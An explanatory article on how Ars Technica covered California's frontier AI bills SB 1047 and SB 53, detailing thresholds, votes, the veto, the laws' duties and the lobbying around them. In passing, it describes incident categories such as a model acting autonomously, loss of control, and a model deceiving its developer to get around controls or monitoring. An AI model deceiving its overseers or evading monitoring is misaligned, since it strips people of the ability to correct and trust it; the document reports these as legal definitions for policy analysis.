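# Ashley Belanger, Ars Technica and the coverage of California's SB 1047 and SB 53

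## Who covered the two bills at Ars Technica

Ashley Belanger is the senior policy reporter at Ars Technica, an American technology news site. In 2024 and 2025, the California Legislature passed two bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models, both introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, Senate Bill (SB) 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Belanger's colleagues Benj Edwards and Kyle Orland wrote Ars's main articles on the bills. Belanger wrote about related matters, including a California law on companion chatbots and a plan in Congress to exempt AI companies from federal rules.

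### Belanger's beat

According to her Ars Technica author page, Belanger covers the social effects of new policies and technologies, and is particularly interested in the regulation of AI, cryptocurrency, social media and the semiconductor industry. She previously worked in investigative science journalism. She has a degree in science writing from MIT, and *Ashley Belanger*, a profile from MIT's Knight Science Journalism programme, lists her earlier work on conditions at Florida domestic violence centres during the pandemic, and on policy decisions about child marriage, gun control, nursing homes and prisons.

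Her AI stories have a similar focus. On October 13, 2025, Belanger reported in *To shield kids, California hikes fake nude fines to $250K max* (2025) that Newsom had signed the first US law on companion bots, chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. The law came after several teenagers killed themselves and lawsuits followed. It requires platforms such as ChatGPT and Character.AI to write and publish protocols for recognising and responding to users' suicidal thoughts. The article also covered deepfake pornography, meaning fake sexual images of real people.

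Newsom had signed SB 53 exactly two weeks before the companion-bot law. Both laws require companies to write down how they handle a danger and publish the document. The companion-bot law responded to deaths that were already before the courts, whereas Wiener's bills dealt mostly with disasters that had not happened.

A month earlier, on September 11, 2025, Belanger had reported critics' objections to the SANDBOX Act in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump* (2025). The bill, by Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. Here too, she asked how relaxing a protective rule would affect the public.

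### The articles and their authors

Edwards wrote the first and the last of the four main Ars articles on the California bills. He was the site's senior AI reporter from 2022 to 2026 and started its AI beat. In July 2024, when SB 1047 had passed the Senate and was pending in the Assembly, he published a long explainer on the bill and the dispute over it.

Orland covered the next two events, the Assembly vote in August 2024 and Newsom's veto in September. A long extract from his August report survives on Slashdot, a technology discussion site, in *California Legislature Passes Controversial 'Kill Switch' AI Safety Bill*. It deals largely with procedure: which votes remained, how long Newsom had to decide, and what the Legislature could do about a veto.

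A year later, Edwards (2025) returned to the story in *California's newly signed AI law*, published on September 30, the day after Newsom signed SB 53. The article presented the law as close to what the large technology companies had been asking for.

Ars Technica's desks overlap. Orland, who wrote about one of the two bills, has been listed as senior gaming editor since 2012 and usually covers the business and culture of video games. By May 2026 one senior editor, Samuel Axon, led both technology and gaming coverage and also wrote about AI, while the managing editor, Eric Bangeman, looked after stories for the policy section. Ars filed Edwards's article on SB 53 under AI and both of Belanger's articles under tech policy. Ars seems to have treated SB 53, at least, as AI news first and policy news second, which would explain why the policy reporter didn't write that article.

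No article by Belanger about SB 1047 or SB 53 has turned up. Edwards and Orland wrote Ars's main coverage of the bills, so the judgements in it are theirs.

### Frontier models and computing operations

Both bills concern frontier models, the most powerful general AI models of their time. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes them as large, general-purpose systems that developers train on vast datasets and reuse across many applications. They include models for language, images and sound. A chatbot and a coding assistant may run on the same underlying model, which is one reason to regulate the model and its developer rather than each product. The companion-bot law regulated the product instead.

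"Most powerful" is no use as a legal test, because the answer changes every few months. Wiener's bills relied on a count of computing operations, the single steps of arithmetic that go into training a model (engineers call them FLOPs). A language model consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer feeds it text in short pieces called tokens, has it predict what comes next, and nudges the parameters to reduce the error. For each parameter and each token this takes about six operations, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. So, roughly:

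operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text would take about that many. (If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward this estimate.) The final version of SB 1047 used the same threshold for its "covered models", but also required a training cost above $100 million. It also covered some models that others derived from these.

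Suppose an AI chip can perform 10^15 operations a second at its peak and 40 percent of that in steady use. Then 25,000 of these chips would need almost four months to reach 10^26 operations. At two dollars per chip per hour, that would cost about $140 million, in the same range as SB 1047's cost condition. No one would reach that total by accident, and a university laboratory would be unlikely to reach it at all.

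The count also appeals to legislators because a developer can estimate it before training begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until people have tested it. The figure of 10^26 had a precedent in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which used it to decide which models' developers had to report to the federal government. According to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, Wiener said that SB 1047 drew heavily on that order.

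Counting operations measures how much computing went into training a model, not how capable the model is. As training methods improve, a model below the threshold can match an older one above it, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less reliable guide to danger. SB 53 partly allows for this by having the California Department of Technology recommend updates to the law every year, though, as Edwards pointed out, the Legislature need not act on them.

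### How a California bill becomes law

A bill that starts in the Senate goes to committees, then to a vote of all 40 senators, and then through the same stages in the 80-member Assembly. If the Assembly changes the text, the Senate must vote again to accept the changes, which is called concurrence. Committee staff write an analysis of the bill for members. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, is 38 pages long and lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. In Sacramento, a sponsor is an outside group that proposes a bill or works for its passage, and the legislator who introduces it is its author.

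SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and the Assembly on August 28. Reports of the Assembly vote differ. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024), gave it as 41 to 9, and Orland gave it as 45 to 11. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, gave it as 49 to 15. The differences probably come from votes added later, since the Assembly lets members add their votes after the roll call if the result stays the same. Both the ayes and the noes rise from one report to the next, and the lowest count of ayes, 41, is exactly the majority a bill needs in the Assembly.

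The governor can then sign the bill, veto it, or do nothing, in which case it becomes law without a signature. For bills from the end of the 2024 session, the deadline was September 30, and Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In Slashdot's extract, Orland called an override "a strong possibility" because the votes for the bill had been so lopsided.

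That was too hopeful, because an override requires two thirds of all members, present or not, which means 27 senators and 54 members of the Assembly. The Senate's 32 votes in May would have been enough, but even the highest of the three Assembly counts was five short. The Assembly vote looked overwhelming because many members had not voted, and in an override an abstention has the same effect as a no. The Legislature had not overridden a governor since around 1980, and it did not override Newsom, so the bill died.

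Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the following January and can do so sooner only with an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. SB 53 followed the usual schedule.

### Why one state's law matters elsewhere

Most of the companies such a law would bind are in California. Edwards cited the state government's count, which put 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies there, and noted that Bay Area firms had received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI and machine-learning start-ups the year before. These companies sell much the same models everywhere, and people outside California can also read any safety document the state makes them publish.

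Other legislatures can also copy the text. SB 53 was the first state statute aimed at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states when he signed it. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, also called it a blueprint. The prediction has held up fairly well. A year later, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counted New York and Illinois as having enacted their own frontier laws, which like California's were built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. How California applies its law may now matter as much as the text. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how the state implements SB 53 will affect AI governance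 in the rest of the country and abroad.

The same reach is a ground for complaint, because a state legislature answers only to its own voters. Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that SB 1047 had galvanised a debate about the proper role of government, particularly below the national level, in regulating AI. Members of Congress joined in, which is unusual for a state bill. Roll Call (2024) counted eight Democrats from California's delegation among the bill's opponents. Congress can also pass a federal law that overrides state law, a step known as preemption, and AI companies have lobbied for one. But when Newsom signed SB 53, Congress was still deadlocked on a comprehensive AI law, as Brookings noted, and AI regulation was left largely to the states.

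### Timeline

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- May 2024: the Senate passes it.
- August 28 and 29, 2024: the Assembly passes an amended version and the Senate concurs.
- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes the bill. In the veto message he announces a working group on AI, as KQED recalled in *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.
- Early 2025: Wiener introduces SB 53, at first a narrower bill.
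- June 2025: the working group publishes its report, which calls for transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers.
- July 9, 2025: Wiener adds transparency duties for the largest AI companies, citing the group's recommendations, in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.
- September 13, 2025: the Senate gives SB 53 its final approval early on a Saturday morning, as reported by Ha (2025), in *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.
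- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs it as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The announcement is the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).
- January 1, 2026: SB 53 takes effect.

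## SB 1047: the arguments and the veto

SB 1047 would have given developers of covered models duties at every stage of a model's life, starting before training. Supporters and opponents often disagreed about what those duties were. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), settles most of these disputes.

### What a developer had to do

The duties were meant to prevent critical harm, which the bill defined as:

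- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- losses on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, where a person who did the same would have committed a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other harms to public safety of comparable gravity.

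The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training a covered model, the developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol was a plan for testing the model and limiting its risks. It had to state when the developer would shut the model down, and be precise enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

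Besides writing the plan, the developer had to take reasonable care that the model did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. In judging it, a court could consider the quality of the plan, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with rivals' plans.

Before releasing the model or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model.

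Once a model was released, its developer would have to report any safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. Incidents could include theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters), a failure of safety controls, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and a senior executive would sign an annual compliance statement.

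The company could not silence or punish employees who went to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner with concerns about critical harm. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

### Enforcement and the August amendments

The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask for a court order or damages. A breach of the whistleblower rules that also violated the state's Labor Code carried that code's own penalty. Any other violation carried a civil penalty only if it caused death, injury, or property loss or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum for that penalty was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

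An earlier draft of the bill allowed penalties before any harm. An amendment limited civil penalties to cases where harm had occurred or was imminent, but the attorney general could still have asked a judge to make a company write a missing protocol. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) calls this the most significant amendment, but overstates it by saying it barred any suit until critical harm was imminent or had occurred. Brookings was right that the amendment greatly weakened the bill, because a company that ignored its safety duties without causing harm or an imminent threat would have risked little more than an order to comply.

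In August 2024, legislators also dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, leaving only civil liability, and replaced a planned Frontier Model Division with a smaller nine-member board. Developers would have to take reasonable care instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Brookings thought the new standard was less rigorous but more predictable, because courts have applied it for centuries.

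### A worked example

Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The first pays a dollar for every 10^18 operations, or $120 million in all. The second trains its model later, when computing costs a third less, and pays $80 million.

The first model is covered, and its developer has all the duties above. If a violation led to harm, the penalty could reach $12 million the first time and $36 million after that. The second model may be just as capable, yet its developer has no duties under the bill, because the training cost too little. If p is the price of one operation in dollars, the bill covered a model only when

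operations > the larger of 10^26 and 100,000,000 / p

At the first company's price, 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, so the two conditions are met at the same point. At half that price, a developer could have used 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the bill fixed the cost threshold at $100 million, adjusted only for inflation. As computing became cheaper, developers could therefore have trained larger models without being covered.

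An amendment added the cost condition. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) reported that an earlier draft had also covered any model that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. That rule would have covered the $80 million model if it performed well enough.

### The supporters' case

Senator Scott Wiener's main argument was that the bill asked companies to do what they had already promised. Google, Meta and OpenAI had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration to manage AI risks, as Fortune (2024) noted, and the bill would have made such promises enforceable. After the Assembly vote, Wiener called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure".

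Two of the most cited researchers in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supported the bill. Hinton, who had led AI work at Google, said that nobody, himself included, had predicted forty years earlier how far AI would progress. He wanted "legislation with real teeth". Bengio (2024) compared AI with cars, electrical appliances and buildings, which all have to meet safety rules. Kohler quotes him calling the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation", since it left companies to design their own tests. *In Support of SB 1047*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, lists Stuart Russell, another leading AI researcher, among the bill's backers.

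Some supporters worked for the companies that the bill would have bound. Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* reports that more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed open letters asking Newsom to approve the bill. In June, current and former OpenAI employees had published a more general letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that AI companies have financial reasons to avoid oversight and that their own governance structures cannot correct this. A California State Assembly committee analysis opened with that letter. The employees' support is better evidence than a company's assurance about itself, because they had seen how the companies handled risk and some were arguing against their employer's interests.

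### The opponents' case

Meta wrote to lawmakers that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google warned in a letter that the state would become one of the least attractive places in the world for the industry, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). CalMatters (2024), a non-profit news site, reports that after the bill passed, Meta added that the bill would break with California's tradition of open-source innovation. OpenAI argued that weapons of mass destruction and similar dangers were national security matters that the federal government should handle.

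The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI start-ups, said the bill would apply to people who merely adapted an existing model. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who was reportedly building an AI start-up, predicted that the bill would "shackle open-source development" and hurt universities in particular. Critics in Congress included two California Democrats. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, said the science of AI safety was too undeveloped to support legal requirements and that legislators should start with harms people could already see, such as deepfakes and discrimination.

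Lofgren's objection is the more serious one. A developer can't take reasonable care to detect a dangerous ability if nobody knows how to test for it. The bill partly addressed this by asking for reasonable tests rather than conclusive ones, but after a disaster, a jury would have had to decide what counted as reasonable.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at first offered to support the bill only if legislators changed it. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with many of the last amendments, and Anthropic requested the limit on early penalties. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this", according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

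Anthropic also said that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years, and it doubted that either the market or Congress would deal with the danger in time. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) groups Anthropic with Elon Musk as a cautious supporter. Anthropic's support undercuts the claim that no frontier developer could accept the bill, though Anthropic had helped to weaken the version it accepted.

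### Model size or use

Many opponents wanted the law to govern what people do with AI. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI start-up, told Fortune (2024) that practical legislation would deal with uses such as autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. This approach is attractive because the same model can write advertisements and help plan a cyberattack, and a law about uses burdens only the second.

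Supporters replied that a law regulating how AI is used mostly applies after the harm is done. That may be enough for a scam, but not for an attack that kills thousands of people, and the attacker would already be breaking the law. Only the developer can test the model before anyone else has it. The disagreement depends largely on how likely one thinks such an attack is. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, thought people greatly overstated the danger of rogue AI. For someone who shares that view, the bill would bring very little benefit for the burdens it imposed.

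California could address both. Wiener pointed out that other bills dealt with many of the harms on Lofgren's list, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before his veto.

### Open models and start-ups

Brookings listed four misrepresentations of the bill. The hardest to judge concerned open models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to download and change. Li had said the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, because a developer can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. A June 20 amendment had already limited the duty for copies to those under the developer's control, but the amended bill still referred to "a covered model" without that limit. Brookings accepted that this was ambiguous. In August legislators added the same limit there, which answered the objection.

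Opponents still had an argument about liability. People can remove an open model's safeguards (Brookings cites a case that took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50), so a jury might decide that publishing a dangerous model's weights was itself careless. Brookings conceded this but noted that existing negligence law might lead to the same result. Bengio, a lifelong supporter of open source, accepted the consequence. He wrote that he did not see openness as "an end in itself", and he worried that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

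The bill's text is less helpful on models that others adapt. A company that further trained (fine-tuned) a covered model took on a developer's duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. At the price in the example above, that many operations would cost $30 million. Opponents feared that below that level, the original developer would be responsible for whatever others did with its model. But the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out the cheap modifications that worried people most. It may have been a drafting mistake, and a court would have had to resolve it.

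The other three misrepresentations are easier to judge. Researchers at Caltech objected that developers could not guarantee a model's safety, but the draft at the time stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty. The start-up investor Y Combinator warned that programmers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, but perjury requires knowingly making a false statement. Some critics replied that an ambitious prosecutor could still abuse the perjury clause, and the Legislature removed it. Despite Andreessen Horowitz's claims about fine-tuning, the bill's thresholds excluded small companies.

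Techdirt's *SB 1047* made a better argument about start-ups, that advances in hardware would bring them over the bill's threshold within five to ten years. This would have been right if the threshold had counted only computing operations, but it also required a training cost of more than $100 million, and cheaper computing moved start-ups further from that amount.

Start-ups might still have suffered indirectly, because many of them build on models that large companies give away. The Nation (2024) quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as predicting that without open models "AI start-ups will just die". His argument depends on the assumption that Meta would have stopped publishing its models because of the bill. That was possible, but it would have been Meta's decision, and Meta had an interest in making the threat sound credible.

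### Sacramento or Washington

OpenAI's argument for a federal law has some merit, since a single national standard would be simpler and the federal government knows more about weapons. Wiener agreed in part. He said he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own, and the bill did not apply where federal law preempted it. But Congress was not close to passing such a law, so leaving the matter to Washington meant having no binding rules for the time being. Wiener also rejected the suggestion that companies would leave California, calling it a "tired" argument, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist. He said people had made similar claims about the state's net neutrality law. Moving would also have achieved little for a company that still sold its models in California.

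### The official vote

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) records the August 28 vote as 48 to 16. Members had until the end of the day to cast late votes (Micheli, 2022, *Vote Changes in the California Legislature*), so Orland's figure for Ars, 45 to 11, was probably correct when he got it. Wiener's count of 49 to 15 has the same total as the official one, so his office may have counted one opponent as a supporter. The official count left supporters six votes short of the number needed to override a veto.

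### The veto and Wiener's reply

Newsom had shown his doubts by May. Orland's August report, as excerpted on Slashdot, quotes him warning that month against over-regulation and chasing "a shiny object". In the same speech, he was struck that the technology's inventors were themselves asking for rules.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. So he rejected OpenAI's main argument. His objections were to the design of the bill:

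- It singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and so it could give the public "a false sense of security".
- It ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.
- It did not rest on enough evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

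In his office's press release *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said the governor was faulting the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much. He called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, since scientists had helped shape it, and complained that the governor's office had not raised these points while the bill could still be amended.

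Newsom's first two objections are compatible, because a law based on actual risk could well cover some small models and exempt some uses of large ones. The example of the $80 million model also supports the first objection. But he did not explain how the state would measure a model's actual risk without requiring someone to test it first. The bill required that testing for every covered model and used size only to determine who had to do it. He also wrote that rules must keep pace with the technology, but did not mention that the bill called for yearly updates to the computing threshold. His second objection is partly right. A company that used a covered model only to sort email would still have needed a protocol and an audit, though the ban on release applied only where there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

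Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that most of its safeguards amounted to having a safety policy, publishing it and following it. Newsom said he would work with the Legislature and outside experts on another approach, and the work of the group he convened led to SB 53.

### The science-fiction framing at Ars

Ars had introduced the bill to its readers in Edwards's July 2024 explainer, *From sci-fi to state law*. He opened with critics' concern about its "overblown focus on existential threats", joked about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, and called the situation behind the shutdown rule "straight-out-of-science-fiction". He said the bill was originally drafted by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who had written that AI might one day supplant humans as the dominant species.

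Edwards relied for criticism on Jeffries and on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology policy expert who dismissed the bill as "fictional-led legislation". Later in the article, according to Slashdot's summary, he added LeCun and Timothy Lee, an Ars contributor, on the danger to open models. Jeffries ran an AI company, and LeCun worked for one of the bill's chief opponents. Edwards also quoted Bengio's endorsement of the bill and allowed that, if Hendrycks was right, it was a common-sense precaution that might not go far enough. But this made the case for the bill depend on Hendrycks's most extreme prediction, even though a person could reject that prediction and still worry about biological weapons.

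The bill's text gives the framing some support. Its definition of critical harm includes a model acting with little oversight, and the Assembly's committee analysis said that the bill dealt with models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". But the text does not support Edwards's claim that the bill focused more on AI acting autonomously than on people misusing it. He combined phrases from two definitions. "Autonomously engaging in behavior" describes one of four kinds of safety incident, while "limited human oversight" belongs to one of four kinds of critical harm. The first two kinds of critical harm, from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure, can occur without autonomy if a person with bad intentions has a capable model.

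Edwards also thought that the reference to "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" implied a degree of agency that language models did not have. But the clause covers conduct that would be a crime if a human had done it, so applying it doesn't require a view about what goes on inside the model.

Orland repeated the emphasis in August, when he linked the "kill switch" to a model that starts posing "novel threats to public safety and security". That phrase comes from the bill's opening findings, where it refers to people using AI to create weapons. The shutdown clause did not mention autonomy and left each developer to specify when it would use the switch.

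## SB 53: did it give the industry what it wanted?

According to the headline of Edwards's September 2025 article, the new law "just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted". The companies won large concessions, many in the last weeks before the final vote. But most of the industry groups that took a position opposed the bill, and they had reason to dislike California's new power under the law to fine a large developer for breaking its own safety promises.

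### From the experts' report to the signing

Fei-Fei Li, former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and UC Berkeley computing dean Jennifer Tour Chayes led the working group that Newsom had announced in his veto message. They published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may act too late, so they proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which companies would design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and others would check.

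Until then, SB 53 had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. Wiener added the transparency duties in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then went further, according to its analysis from that month, *SB 53* (2025). It required yearly outside audits to carry out the experts' recommendation on third-party assessment, starting in 2030 to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow.

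Legislators dropped the audits before the final vote. A September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 ways they had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed whistleblower protection for contractors, and raised the revenue that makes a developer "large" from $100 million to $500 million. Companies would no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from models they used internally. Legislators made the bill stricter in one way, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

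The Senate approved the resulting bill 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). When Newsom signed it, the announcement by the Office of the Governor of California quoted the group's three leaders as saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles. The cautious wording was apt, because the bill had lost much of the means of verifying companies' claims while keeping most of the provisions that relied on trusting them.

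### What the law requires

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a small laboratory that belongs to a very large company counts as a large developer.

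Every frontier developer must:

- publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury
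- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report serious dangers and violations, without retaliation.

A large developer must also:

- publish a safety framework and comply with it
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification
- include summaries of its risk assessments in each transparency report, and say how far outside evaluators took part
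- send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

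The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. The violations are missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failing to follow the developer's own framework.

Suppose two companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. One had revenue of $600 million last year, while the other had $50 million and is funded mostly by investors. Both release their models without a transparency report. On March 1, each discovers that it lost control of its model for a time and that someone was injured. The danger has passed, so both companies have until March 16 to report the incident, but neither does.

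The larger company has committed two violations and faces a penalty of up to $2 million, a third of one percent of its revenue. If it also skipped a test it promised in its framework, the maximum rises to $3 million. The smaller company broke the same two duties, but SB 53 sets no civil penalty for it and never required it to write a framework. The attorney general might still try to sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

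For the largest companies, a $1 million penalty is tiny. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in that much in less than half an hour. It would probably worry more about bad publicity or a wider investigation.

### Is the law voluntary?

Edwards correctly wrote that the law does not mandate safety tests, specify standards or require independent verification. A framework must describe how the developer "approaches" subjects such as dangerous capabilities and outside evaluators, but according to the September analysis, developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. A company could apparently write that it uses no outside evaluators and still comply.

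Edwards was only half right that the protective measures "remain largely voluntary", because a company chooses what to promise in its framework but then has to keep those promises. He mentioned the $1 million penalty but tied it to the reporting requirements, and he missed that it also applies when a company breaks its framework. At the end of the article he complained of disclosure "without enforcement mechanisms", which contradicts his account of the penalty. A better objection would have been that vague promises are hard to break, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise little.

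Edwards also thought the rules probably matched what the major companies already did. The Legislature largely agreed, finding in the bill that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, though not all of them reported enough. But companies can abandon a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies, had warned that many of them were quietly walking back safety commitments. Under SB 53, a large company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the weaker version and justify it.

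### Did the companies want it?

Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Edwards quoted its co-founder Jack Clark calling the safeguards "practical". The September analysis named no other frontier developer as a supporter. The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments, so their objections to the final text may have been milder.

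OpenAI's position is less clear. In an August 2025 letter, it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on harmonising it with other standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company as having fought the law. Kwon's statement may be literally true, but asking a state to accept other governments' rules in place of its own is a substantial request. OpenAI got a small part of what it asked for, since the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if that rule is about as strict or stricter.

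The headline is therefore overstated. The industry heavily shaped the bill, but much of the industry would have preferred no state law. Edwards himself reported that companies were lobbying for federal legislation to override state AI rules, which suggests that SB 53 did not give them exactly what they wanted.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

While the bill was pending, OpenAI subpoenaed one of its sponsors, the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time to serve him. He said OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had in effect asked for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the company's corporate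 restructuring, including journalists.

OpenAI sent the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk over that restructuring. Kwon replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so it was normal for OpenAI to ask who funded the group and whether Musk was involved. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode. Kwon's reply explains the questions about money, but it is less convincing on the messages about SB 53, because a state transparency bill had little to do with whether OpenAI could change its corporate form.

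### Too weak, too strict, or a first step

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, published much of the criticism that the law is too weak. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators weakened the bill after the industry lobbied them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) examined the late amendments that narrowed who qualifies as a whistleblower.

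SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming has to rely on an older state law, which protects reports of lawbreaking, including breaches of SB 53, but not reports of dangers that break no law. Safety staff did gain something, so "illusion" is too strong a word. If one of them shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The omission of contractors is more serious, since companies often hire outsiders to look for dangerous behaviour before a release.

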